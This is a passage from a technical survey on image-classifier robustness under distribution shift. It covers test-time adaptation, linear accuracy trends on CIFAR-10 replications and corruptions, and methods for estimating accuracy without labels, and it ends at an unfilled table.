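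The effect of adaptation also depends on the network, because transformers usually have no batch normalisation layers to recompute. *MIRA* (2026) applied Tent to a CLIP vision transformer at severity 5, in a single run with ten times the usual learning rate. The adapted model gave its chosen answers an average probability of 94% but was right only 53% of the time. MIRA's modified version of Tent reached 54% accuracy.

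### Why adapted and fixed models need separate rankings

A fixed classifier's prediction $f_{\theta_0}(x_t)$ depends only on its trained weights $\theta_0$ and the current image $x_t$. An adapted classifier's weights also depend on earlier test images, and often on the rest of the current batch. Its score therefore reflects the combination of the network, the adaptation method and the particular stream of test images.

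If adaptive and fixed classifiers are ranked together, very different ones could look equally good. With Tent, the standard Wide ResNet reaches 81.4% at severity 5, close to the 82.1% of Kireev and colleagues' AugMix-trained ResNet-18. The AugMix network keeps its score if the images arrive one at a time or sorted by class, whereas Tent can fail in both cases. Tent could be a good choice for a camera that films varied scenes in fog for an hour, but a poor one for a camera that takes a single picture.

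Fixed classifiers should not have trained on the test corruptions, while an adapting classifier learns from thousands of images that contain them. CoTTA even adds Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions, to its altered copies of the images. The pruned ensemble near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard is a borderline case because its selection step uses a batch of test images.

A separate ranking for adaptation methods would need a fixed network, batch size, image order and reset rule. It should arguably limit computing time as well. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* feeds images to each method at a constant speed, so slow methods fall behind. Under this rule, SHOT, from 2020, outperformed SAR, a more sophisticated method from 2023. Each entry should also give the same network's error without adaptation, so readers can see whether adapting helped.

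## Does accuracy on CIFAR-10 already predict the ranking?

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicts a classifier's rank on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 very well. Across 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, it accounts for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on either set, after a change of scale. How well it predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10-C depends on the corruption and the training method. It predicts accuracy on images with added fog almost as well as it predicts accuracy on new photographs, but it predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise poorly.

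### The line for CIFAR-10.1

Recht and colleagues plotted each classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 against its clean accuracy. The points lie close to a straight line, the linear trend. In percentages, it is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7$$

Refitting the line to 100,000 random resamples gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.63 to 1.76 for the slope. The order of the classifiers barely changes between the two test sets. The AutoAugment network is first and random features are last on both. In between, Shake-Shake with Cutout moves from sixth to fifth, the Wide ResNet from 16th to 14th and ResNet-110 from 23rd to 24th.

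The line also gives a fairer measure of robustness than the accuracy drop, which is smaller for almost any accurate classifier. If $\beta$ is the function that turns clean accuracy into predicted new accuracy, the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f))$$

Shake-Shake with Cutout has a clean accuracy of 97.1%, so the line predicts 1.69 × 97.1 − 72.7 = 91.4%. It scores 93.0%, so its effective robustness is 1.6 points. ResNet-110 has a predicted score of 85.3% and scores 85.2%, so its effective robustness is about zero.

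### The probit scale

The straight line can't be right over the whole range of accuracies. It predicts that a perfect classifier would score 96.3% on CIFAR-10.1 and that a classifier with 43% clean accuracy would score zero, which is worse than guessing.

The usual remedy is to plot both accuracies on a probit scale. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy, written $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, is the $z$ at which this share equals the accuracy. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. An ordinary axis squeezes the best classifiers together, even though going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors. The probit scale stretches out the region near 100%, so that step is about as long as the step from 50% to 60%. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found that the probit scale raised $R^2$, the share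 of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, from 0.98 to 1.0 after rounding.

The table applies the probit scale to seven of Recht and colleagues' classifiers. The values in the last column would hold if every classifier lost exactly 0.45 on that scale.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | Loss on the probit scale | Straight-line prediction | Prediction from a constant probit loss |
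|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 0.42 | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 0.47 | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 0.47 | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 0.44 | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| cuda-convnet, an early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 0.44 | 76.9% | 77.3% |
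| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 | 72.0% | 73.0% |

Subtracting 0.45 from each classifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy on the probit scale predicts all seven accuracies on the new photographs to within half a point. The drop shrinks from 12.5 points for random features to 2.9 for AutoAugment because the same probit loss equals fewer percentage points near 100%. The better networks therefore need not have any special ability to cope with new photographs.

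The choice of scale matters when judging a single classifier. Shake-Shake's effective robustness is 1.6 points measured against the straight line but 0.4 points measured against the constant probit loss. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 starts at 91.8%, so it excludes the accuracy predicted by the straight line and includes the one predicted by the constant probit loss.

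A worse classifier can also have higher effective robustness. Replacing a random tenth of the AutoAugment network's answers with random guesses would lower its accuracy to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 87.0% on CIFAR-10.1. The straight line predicts only 78.7% on CIFAR-10.1 for a classifier with that CIFAR-10 accuracy, so the altered network would have an effective robustness of 8.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the original. Miller and colleagues note that mixing in random guesses can always move a classifier off the trend in this way, and they recommend reporting both accuracies alongside any claim of robustness.

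### A model of difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues show how a line on the probit scale could arise. Their model gives each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(s-\tau)$$

A classifier whose skill equals the image's difficulty is right half the time. The difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

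To find the classifier's accuracy on the whole set, let $Z$ be a random number from a standard bell curve. By the definition of $\Phi$, the probability of a correct answer is the probability that $Z$ is at most $s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau$ is at most $s$. The sum of two independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve, here with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. The accuracy is therefore

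$$\text{acc} = P(Z+\tau\leq s) = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Taking the probit of both sides removes $\Phi$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the classifier's probit accuracies on the old and new test sets, then

$$a_1 = \frac{s-\mu_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{s-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

Solving the first equation for $s$ and substituting the result into the second gives

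$$a_2 = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\,a_1 + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

The equation no longer contains the classifier's skill, so every classifier lies on the same line. The slope depends on how much difficulty varies within each set, and the constant depends on which set is harder on average. Under this model, the near-constant loss of 0.45 would mean that difficulty varies about as much in CIFAR-10.1 as in the original test set, and that CIFAR-10.1 images are somewhat harder on average.

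Recht and colleagues do not present this model as the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, and it does not identify what makes an image hard. An earlier version divided images into an easy and a hard group and changed only their proportions. It produced a straight line on ordinary axes, which fits the data less well.

### Explanations from geometry and from shared errors

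Miller and colleagues model the data rather than an abstract difficulty. They consider two classes of points in a high-dimensional space, each forming a round Gaussian cloud. The shift can change the distance between the two centres, widen or narrow both clouds by the same factor, and push the centres in a random direction. Their theorem covers linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a flat boundary. If the classifier does not depend on the random direction, its probit accuracy after the shift is close to a fixed multiple of its probit accuracy before. That multiple is the factor by which the distance changed divided by the factor by which the width changed.

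The random push has little effect because, in a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction a classifier already uses. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line, although the theorem does not cover them.

The theorem explains why the relationship is linear better than it explains the specific line for CIFAR-10.1. The line it predicts has no constant term, so the ratio of new to old probit accuracy should be the same for every classifier, but in the table above it rises from 0.58 for random features to 0.79 for AutoAugment. The theorem also covers only two classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten.

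Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes, and they don't assume bell curves. Suppose we have three classifiers, and each better one correctly labels every image that the weaker ones do. The second also gets some images right that the first misses, and the third gets some right that the second misses. If each of these two groups makes up a larger or smaller share of the new test set by about the same factor, the three classifiers fall roughly on a line when their new accuracy is plotted against their old accuracy.

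Nesting alone does not guarantee that accuracies on the old and new data fall on a line. In Mania and Sra's example, three nested classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the old data score 50%, 90% and 90% on the new data. The share of images that only the second and third classifiers get right rises from 10% to 40%, and the share that only the third gets right falls from 10% to zero, so the second classifier lies 20 points above the line between the other two. The proof therefore also requires that no pattern of right and wrong answers among any three classifiers becomes much more or less common on the new data.

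Real classifiers are only roughly nested, because a weaker model is sometimes right where a stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, the probability of this was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. If that probability is at most 5% and the shift is as large as the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can all lie within 4.2 points of one line.

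The guarantee is much weaker for CIFAR-10.1. Mania and Sra found that the frequency of some patterns of right and wrong answers could be as high as 2.7 times their frequency on CIFAR-10, plus two percentage points. These patterns were rare, each covering at most 3% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the argument allows some exceptions. Still, the CIFAR-10.1 points lie closer to a line than the theory guarantees.

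### Tests on a thousand classifiers

Miller and colleagues tested the trend on their much larger collection of classifiers. The fits in the table use the probit scale.

| Test set | Classifiers | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| STL-10, nine classes | 456 | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part only | 949 | 0.991 |
| Fog (CIFAR-10-C) | 790 | 0.990 |
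| Brightness (CIFAR-10-C) | 519 | 0.940 |

They also varied one thing at a time. For ResNets, they changed the depth from 18 to 101 layers and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10, and they tested every network after each of 350 passes through the training data. They trained other classifiers on 1,000 to 40,000 images. All of these changes moved classifiers along the CIFAR-10.2 line, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 in each case. The same held for CINIC-10 and for fog.

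This helps when choosing between ordinary training settings, because a setting that raises clean accuracy should also raise accuracy on new photographs by a predictable amount. It also means that a new method is not necessarily especially robust just because it scores higher on CIFAR-10.1, since training an ordinary network for longer could have the same effect.

A high $R^2$ does not guarantee the right order among classifiers with similar accuracy, because including very weak and very strong classifiers raises $R^2$. Miller and colleagues conjecture that every classifier trained in the ordinary way lies within one percentage point of the CIFAR-10.1 curve. If so, two classifiers must keep their order when their predicted CIFAR-10.1 accuracies differ by more than two points. With a slope of 1.69, that corresponds to a difference of about 1.2 points in CIFAR-10 accuracy, and many published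 methods differ by less.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures the ranking more directly, as the share of classifier pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. All 21 pairs among the seven classifiers in the earlier table keep their order, so $\tau$ is 1, but their accuracies are well spread out. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses $\tau$ to compare ordinary and shifted accuracy for 3,000 transformer designs on eight variants of ImageNet. A similar comparison on CIFAR-10.1, limited to networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, would test the trend harder than another fit over the full range.

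### Pretraining and adversarial training

In Miller and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10 were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, on both the old photographs and the new ones. However, they lay on the same line as the networks trained from scratch, while the zero-shot ImageNet models lay above it.

Miller and colleagues also trained networks to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes using only the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10. These networks were more accurate than the zero-shot models and closer to the line, but still above it. CLIP was also above the line when its weights were kept fixed and only a new last layer was trained on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to reduce a network's effective robustness, even though it raises accuracy.

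Training on extra images does not always lift a network above the trend. One network in the collection was also trained on images from Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, but it fell exactly on the trend line for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues suggest that selecting the extra images with a model trained on CIFAR-10 removed much of their variety.

Adversarial training made no difference on CIFAR-10.1 either. Recht and colleagues tested one network trained to resist small changes to every pixel, and it fell almost exactly on the line. On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, special training methods can separate networks with the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot predict how those networks rank. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the standard Wide ResNet and the ResNet-18 trained with AugMix and RLAT have almost the same clean accuracy but are 16 points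 apart on the corrupted images.

### Why Gaussian noise breaks the trend

Even among networks without such special training, the trend depends on the corruption. Miller and colleagues found close linear trends for fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic transformation, spatter and saturate, all with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94. The last two are among the four extra corruptions, so this list covers only six of the main 15, and it includes none of the noise corruptions. Several corruptions showed no linear trend at all, and many gave tighter trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, for reasons that remain unclear.

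Gaussian noise is one of the worst cases, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. The noise in CIFAR-10-C is isotropic, so it disturbs every pattern in the picture equally. In natural pictures, by contrast, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so broad patterns vary a lot from one picture to the next and fine patterns vary little. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records this structure.

In the theory, a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has a probit accuracy of

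$$\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}} \ \text{ on clean data and } \ \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta+\sigma'^2\|\theta\|^2}} \ \text{ on noisy data,}$$

where $\mu$ now stands for the class centre and $\sigma'^2$ for the variance of the noise. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma'^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}$$

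The classifiers fall on a line through the origin only if this ratio is the same for all of them. With isotropic noise, the ratio depends on $\theta$ unless the clean data also varies equally in every direction.

Suppose two classifiers both have a probit accuracy of 2 on clean data, which is an accuracy of 97.7%. Classifier A relies on a broad pattern with a variance of 1, and classifier B on a fine pattern with a variance of 0.05. Noise that adds 0.25 to each variance lowers A's probit accuracy to $2/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 1.79, which is an accuracy of 96.3%. It lowers B's to $2/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.82, which is 79.3%, so the two are now 17 points apart. If the noise instead increases each variance by 25%, both end up at 96.3%.

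Miller and colleagues tested this prediction with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. The same networks followed a much tighter line on this noise, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The result also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that networks handle noise better when they ignore fine detail. Clean accuracy does not measure how heavily a network relies on fine detail, so it cannot show how much accuracy the network will lose to the noise.

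The explanation may extend to fog, which adds mostly broad, smooth patterns like those in natural images. But the theory describes linear classifiers and Gaussian data, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet explain which real shifts produce a trend.

### How adaptation restores the trend

Test-time adaptation can restore the linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested seven adaptation methods on dozens of network designs. For Gaussian noise at severity 5, the $R^2$ between clean and noisy accuracy was at most 0.4 without adaptation. It rose to 0.99 when the networks recomputed their batch normalisation statistics, and to 1.0 with Tent.

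To find out why, they looked at the features that each network passes to its last layer. For every class, they compared the average features of clean and noisy images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Recomputing the statistics raised this similarity from 0.69 to 0.99, and the similarity of the covariances from 0.75 to 0.97. After this adaptation, the noise therefore changes little except the scale of the features, which is the condition under which Miller and colleagues' theorem gives a line. The measured changes in scale imply a slope of 0.751, close to the fitted slope of 0.758.

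Adaptation can restore the linear trend between clean and noisy accuracy even when the noisy accuracy is still much lower. On ImageNet-C shot noise, the adapted networks still lost about 40 points, but their results fell close to a line. On CIFAR-10.1, the trend was already strong and stayed strong even when adaptation lowered accuracy.

Kim and colleagues used the restored trend to choose settings for Tent, such as the learning rate and batch size. On CIFAR-10-C, the version with the highest clean accuracy was within 0.36 points of the best, on average. This method worked less well for choosing learning rates on ImageNet-C, where the chosen version was 9.7 points below the best.

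However, Kim and colleagues updated each network on a batch of corrupted images before testing it on both clean and corrupted ones. The score that predicts the ranking is therefore the adapted network's accuracy on clean images, rather than the clean accuracy that papers normally publish. The method also depends on the network's design. T3A, which adapts only the last layer, gave a weaker trend, with an $R^2$ of 0.80.

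### Weak and inverse trends elsewhere

Some other datasets show no reliable trend. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The shifted test set comes from a hospital not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

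In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on the hospitals seen in training did worse on the new one. The pattern was much clearer with a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. They also found inverse trends, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

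An inverse trend can arise when a feature helps classification on the familiar data but is misleading on the new data. If cows appear on grass in the training pictures and on sand in the new ones, a classifier that relies more on grass will be more accurate on the familiar data and less accurate on the new data. Picking the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy then favors one that relies too much on the background.

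Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they compared too narrow a range of classifiers. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse trend disappeared.

This criticism applies only partly to the CIFAR-10 replications. Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the training data, and those networks stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line. But a fit over such a wide range of accuracies could still hide a slight inverse pattern among the best versions. A stronger test would be to train CIFAR-10 classifiers with a method that forces them to rely on different features, then check each network's versions separately.

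There is also less reason to expect an inverse trend on the replications. They come from the same image source as CIFAR-10 and closely match its subjects, so a clue that helps on the old photographs should usually help on the new ones. Teney and colleagues cite a study in which Kaplun and colleagues found a subset of CIFAR images on which accuracy falls as general accuracy rises. But that subset was singled out for this property, so it is weak evidence about photographs that people chose without looking at any classifier's predictions.

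Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture of a linear trend to particular pairs of datasets and to ordinary training, and they list Camelyon17 and Gaussian noise as exceptions. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal ordinary accuracy can differ widely under a shift. Miller and colleagues reply that this happens under only some shifts, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Scores on two shifted test sets can correlate mostly because both follow clean accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of text classifiers, controls for this with partial correlations. It fits a model that predicts each shifted score from ordinary accuracy, subtracts the prediction and correlates what remains. For CIFAR-10, the equivalent test is whether classifiers with high effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 also have it on CIFAR-10.2. Two of the most accurate networks in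 Miller and colleagues' collection, both trained on extra unlabelled images, scored higher on CIFAR-10.1 than their CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted, but lower than predicted on CIFAR-10.2.

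## Can accuracy on shifted images be estimated without labels?

Accuracy on shifted images can often be estimated without labels, though not for every kind of shift. The best methods estimate a network's accuracy to within about one percentage point on CIFAR-10.1, about four on CIFAR-10.2 and one to four on CIFAR-10-C. Estimates that are close on average can still rank networks in the wrong order, which is a bigger problem on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 than on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C.

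### The task

Someone who deploys a classifier usually has plenty of new images but no labels for them. The task is to predict the classifier's accuracy on those images using only the classifier, the unlabelled images and some held-out labelled images from the original distribution.

CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CIFAR-10-C have labels, so researchers can test such methods by hiding the labels, estimating accuracy and then checking the estimate. They usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. A useful method must have a smaller error than assuming that accuracy stays the same, which is wrong by 8.3 points for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.1.

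Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy without labels for every shift. Unlabelled images show which pictures have become more common, but not which labels are correct for them. Suppose a new set contains many blurry brown animals that a classifier calls deer. Its accuracy is high if they are deer and low if they are horses, but the images and the classifier's answers are the same in both cases. Every method therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not, about how the images changed.

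### Confidence and calibration

A network's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to its top class. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it labels 80% of images correctly among those where its confidence is 80%. To measure calibration, researchers sort the $N$ test images into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error is

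$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

If a network stayed calibrated on shifted images, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so no other estimator would be needed. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, because overconfidence on some predictions and underconfidence on others partly cancel in the average.

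In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-20 on 16 kinds of CIFAR-10-C corruption at all five severities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity rose, whichever method they used to improve the confidence values. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, across the 80 conditions.

| Method | Median | Upper quartile |
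|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Dropout, averaging predictions with random parts of the network switched off | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble, averaging ten separately trained networks | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing which class it ranks first. Researchers choose $T$ on clean images, where the network is less overconfident than on heavily distorted ones, so the correction is too small for the distorted images. Ensembles held up best under strong corruption, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or high severity, so the ensembles' advantage did not come just from having more filters.

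A later fix is to choose $T$ using distorted images instead. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) apply a known corruption at several strengths to labelled images and find the best $T$ for each strength. For a new unlabelled set, they use the $T$ from the corrupted set whose average confidence is closest to that of the new set. This assumes that two shifts with the same effect on confidence have the same effect on accuracy. They illustrate the method with two artificial distortions of ImageNet, and the assumption is more likely to hold between two distortions than between a distortion and new photographs.

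Newer estimators still have to correct for overconfidence. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which average confidence differed from true accuracy by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10.1, 8.0 on CIFAR-10.2 and 6.6 on CIFAR-10-C.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), counts confident answers instead of averaging their confidence. It gives each image a score $s(x)$, which can be the network's confidence or the negative entropy of its predicted probabilities. It then finds the threshold $t$ at which, on labelled original images,

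$$\text{share of images with } s(x)<t \;=\; \text{error rate}$$

ATC estimates accuracy on the shifted images as the share with $s(x)\geq t$. If a network mislabels 500 of 10,000 original images, ATC sets $t$ so that 500 of the 10,000 score below it. If 1,300 of 10,000 foggy images then score below $t$, ATC estimates an accuracy of 87% in fog.

The number of images below the threshold has to match the number that the network got wrong, both before and after the shift, but they need not be the same images. This is a weaker requirement than calibration, because the confidence values can be far too high. With a DenseNet, Garg and colleagues found that accuracy estimates from the threshold were off by an average of 2.9 points on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.9 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 6.9 and 11.9 for estimates from average confidence.

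Garg and colleagues also analysed ATC on a toy problem with two features, one that always predicts the class and one that is only correlated with it. ATC estimates accuracy correctly if the shift changes only how often the second feature matches the class. If the first feature becomes less pronounced in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

Accuracy estimates have larger errors when a familiar class contains new kinds of object. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on a collection built from ImageNet in which the training and test pictures of a class can show different species. For classes of living things, ATC's estimates were off by 4.2 points when the species stayed the same and 11.4 when they changed. The other methods did worse. CIFAR-10.1 does not test this weakness much, because its creators closely matched CIFAR-10's keywords. A set of aircraft types absent from CIFAR-10 would be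 a harder case.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured the agreement between two neural networks, which is the share of images on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. This requires no labels. On many shifted sets, accuracy follows a linear trend against accuracy on the original test set when both are plotted on the probit scale. Baek and colleagues found that agreement does too, usually along nearly the same line.

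The simple version of their method has three steps:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on the original images and on the shifted ones.
2. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line with slope $a$ and constant $b$.
3. Put each network's clean accuracy into that line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{estimated accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy}) + b$$

Take a network with a clean accuracy of 95%, which is 1.645 on the probit scale. For CIFAR-10.1, Baek and colleagues' agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and a constant of −0.205. The estimate is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205, or 1.205, which converts back to 88.6%. The line they fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%, so the estimate is only 0.7 points too high. The same calculation for other sets gives:

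| Test set | Estimate from the agreement line | Accuracy on the true line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 87.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 84.0% | 83.3% |

The simple version gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same clean accuracy. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreements with the others. For networks 1 and 2, write $\text{agr}$ for their agreement and add a prime for values on the shifted images. If accuracy and agreement lie on the same line, then

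$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}'_1)+\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}'_2)}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}') + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr})\right)$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without new labels. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every unknown accuracy.

A researcher with only one network can use versions of it saved during training in place of independently trained networks. Baek and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18, and their estimate was off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 1.1 for a collection of independently trained networks. The method does not extend to older kinds of classifier such as nearest neighbours and random forests. On foggy images, the accuracies of these classifiers follow the same line as those of neural networks, but their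 agreements follow a different line.

Unlike ATC, this method lets users partly check its reliability without labels. Where accuracy has no linear trend, as on the hospital images of Camelyon17, agreement has none either. ALine-D was off by 5.5 points there, still less than ATC's 11.9. Gaussian noise also breaks the accuracy trend, so it should break the agreement trend too.

### Errors on the three test sets

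Baek and colleagues compared the methods on many networks. The table gives each method's mean absolute error in percentage points. Difference of confidences subtracts the fall in average confidence from clean accuracy. Raw agreement uses the agreement between two networks directly as the estimate.

| Test set | ALine-D | ATC | Difference of confidences | Average confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
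| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, saturate | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

ALine-D and ATC are nearly tied on most of these sets, though ATC does worse on weak networks. On CIFAR-10.1, both methods' errors are within the test set's margin of error. The three corruptions in the table are easy cases because they all follow a close linear trend. Across all of CIFAR-10-C, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues measured an error of 2.3 points for ATC.

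The self-check fails on CIFAR-10.2 because agreement follows an almost perfect line ($R^2$ of 0.996) but with the wrong slope. The slope is 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy. Baek and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two slopes on the other five sets they tested.

In Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues' tests, six of seven estimators were about three points further off on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1. Networks evidently give similarly confident answers on the two sets but are right less often on CIFAR-10.2. Wrong labels could explain this gap, because they lower measured accuracy without changing any network's confidence or agreement. About 70 more wrong labels among the 2,000 test images would be enough. Images that networks confidently misclassify could also produce the gap, and an estimator couldn't distinguish the two causes.

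The seventh estimator was a version of ALSA, a method that Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues developed themselves. ALSA uses a network's raw outputs because converting them to probabilities discards information. Adding the same number to all ten outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA uses labelled original images to learn a set of anchor points among the possible outputs, some surrounded mostly by correct answers and others mostly by mistakes. For a new image, it adds up the influence of the anchors and converts the total into a probability that the network's answer is correct. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities.

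Two versions of ALSA differ only in how an anchor's influence fades with distance:

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| ALSA, Gaussian influence | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| ALSA, exponential influence | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

The 0.6 on CIFAR-10.2 is striking but may be partly luck. If CIFAR-10.2 is three points harder than networks' confidence suggests, a method that underestimated accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10.1 would be almost exactly right on CIFAR-10.2. Without labels, a user could not know which version to choose. Neither version beats ATC on CIFAR-10-C.

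Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues also criticise ATC for using one threshold for all classes, because a network may be reliable at 70% confidence on ships but not on cats. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares class-specific versions of several estimators with the ordinary ones on 95 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. In many comparisons, the class-specific version of ATC had about half the error of the ordinary one.

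### CIFAR-10-Warehouse

Three test sets are a small sample for judging an estimator, and 95 distortions add limited variety because they all alter the same photographs. For *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) collected 180 new test sets with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 608,691 images in all. They gathered 143 of the sets from seven search engines and photo sites, using searches such as a class name combined with a colour, and for 48 of these they also asked for cartoons. They made the other 37 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, including some that show objects in unnatural settings. They removed unsuitable images by hand, and most sets contain between 1,000 and 6,000 images.

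They tested 40 classifiers on these sets, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and on 188 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The nuclear norm in the table is higher when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. Fréchet distance measures how far the network's features on the new images are from those on the original ones.

| Method | Error on the corrupted sets | Error on CIFAR-10-Warehouse |
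|---|---|---|
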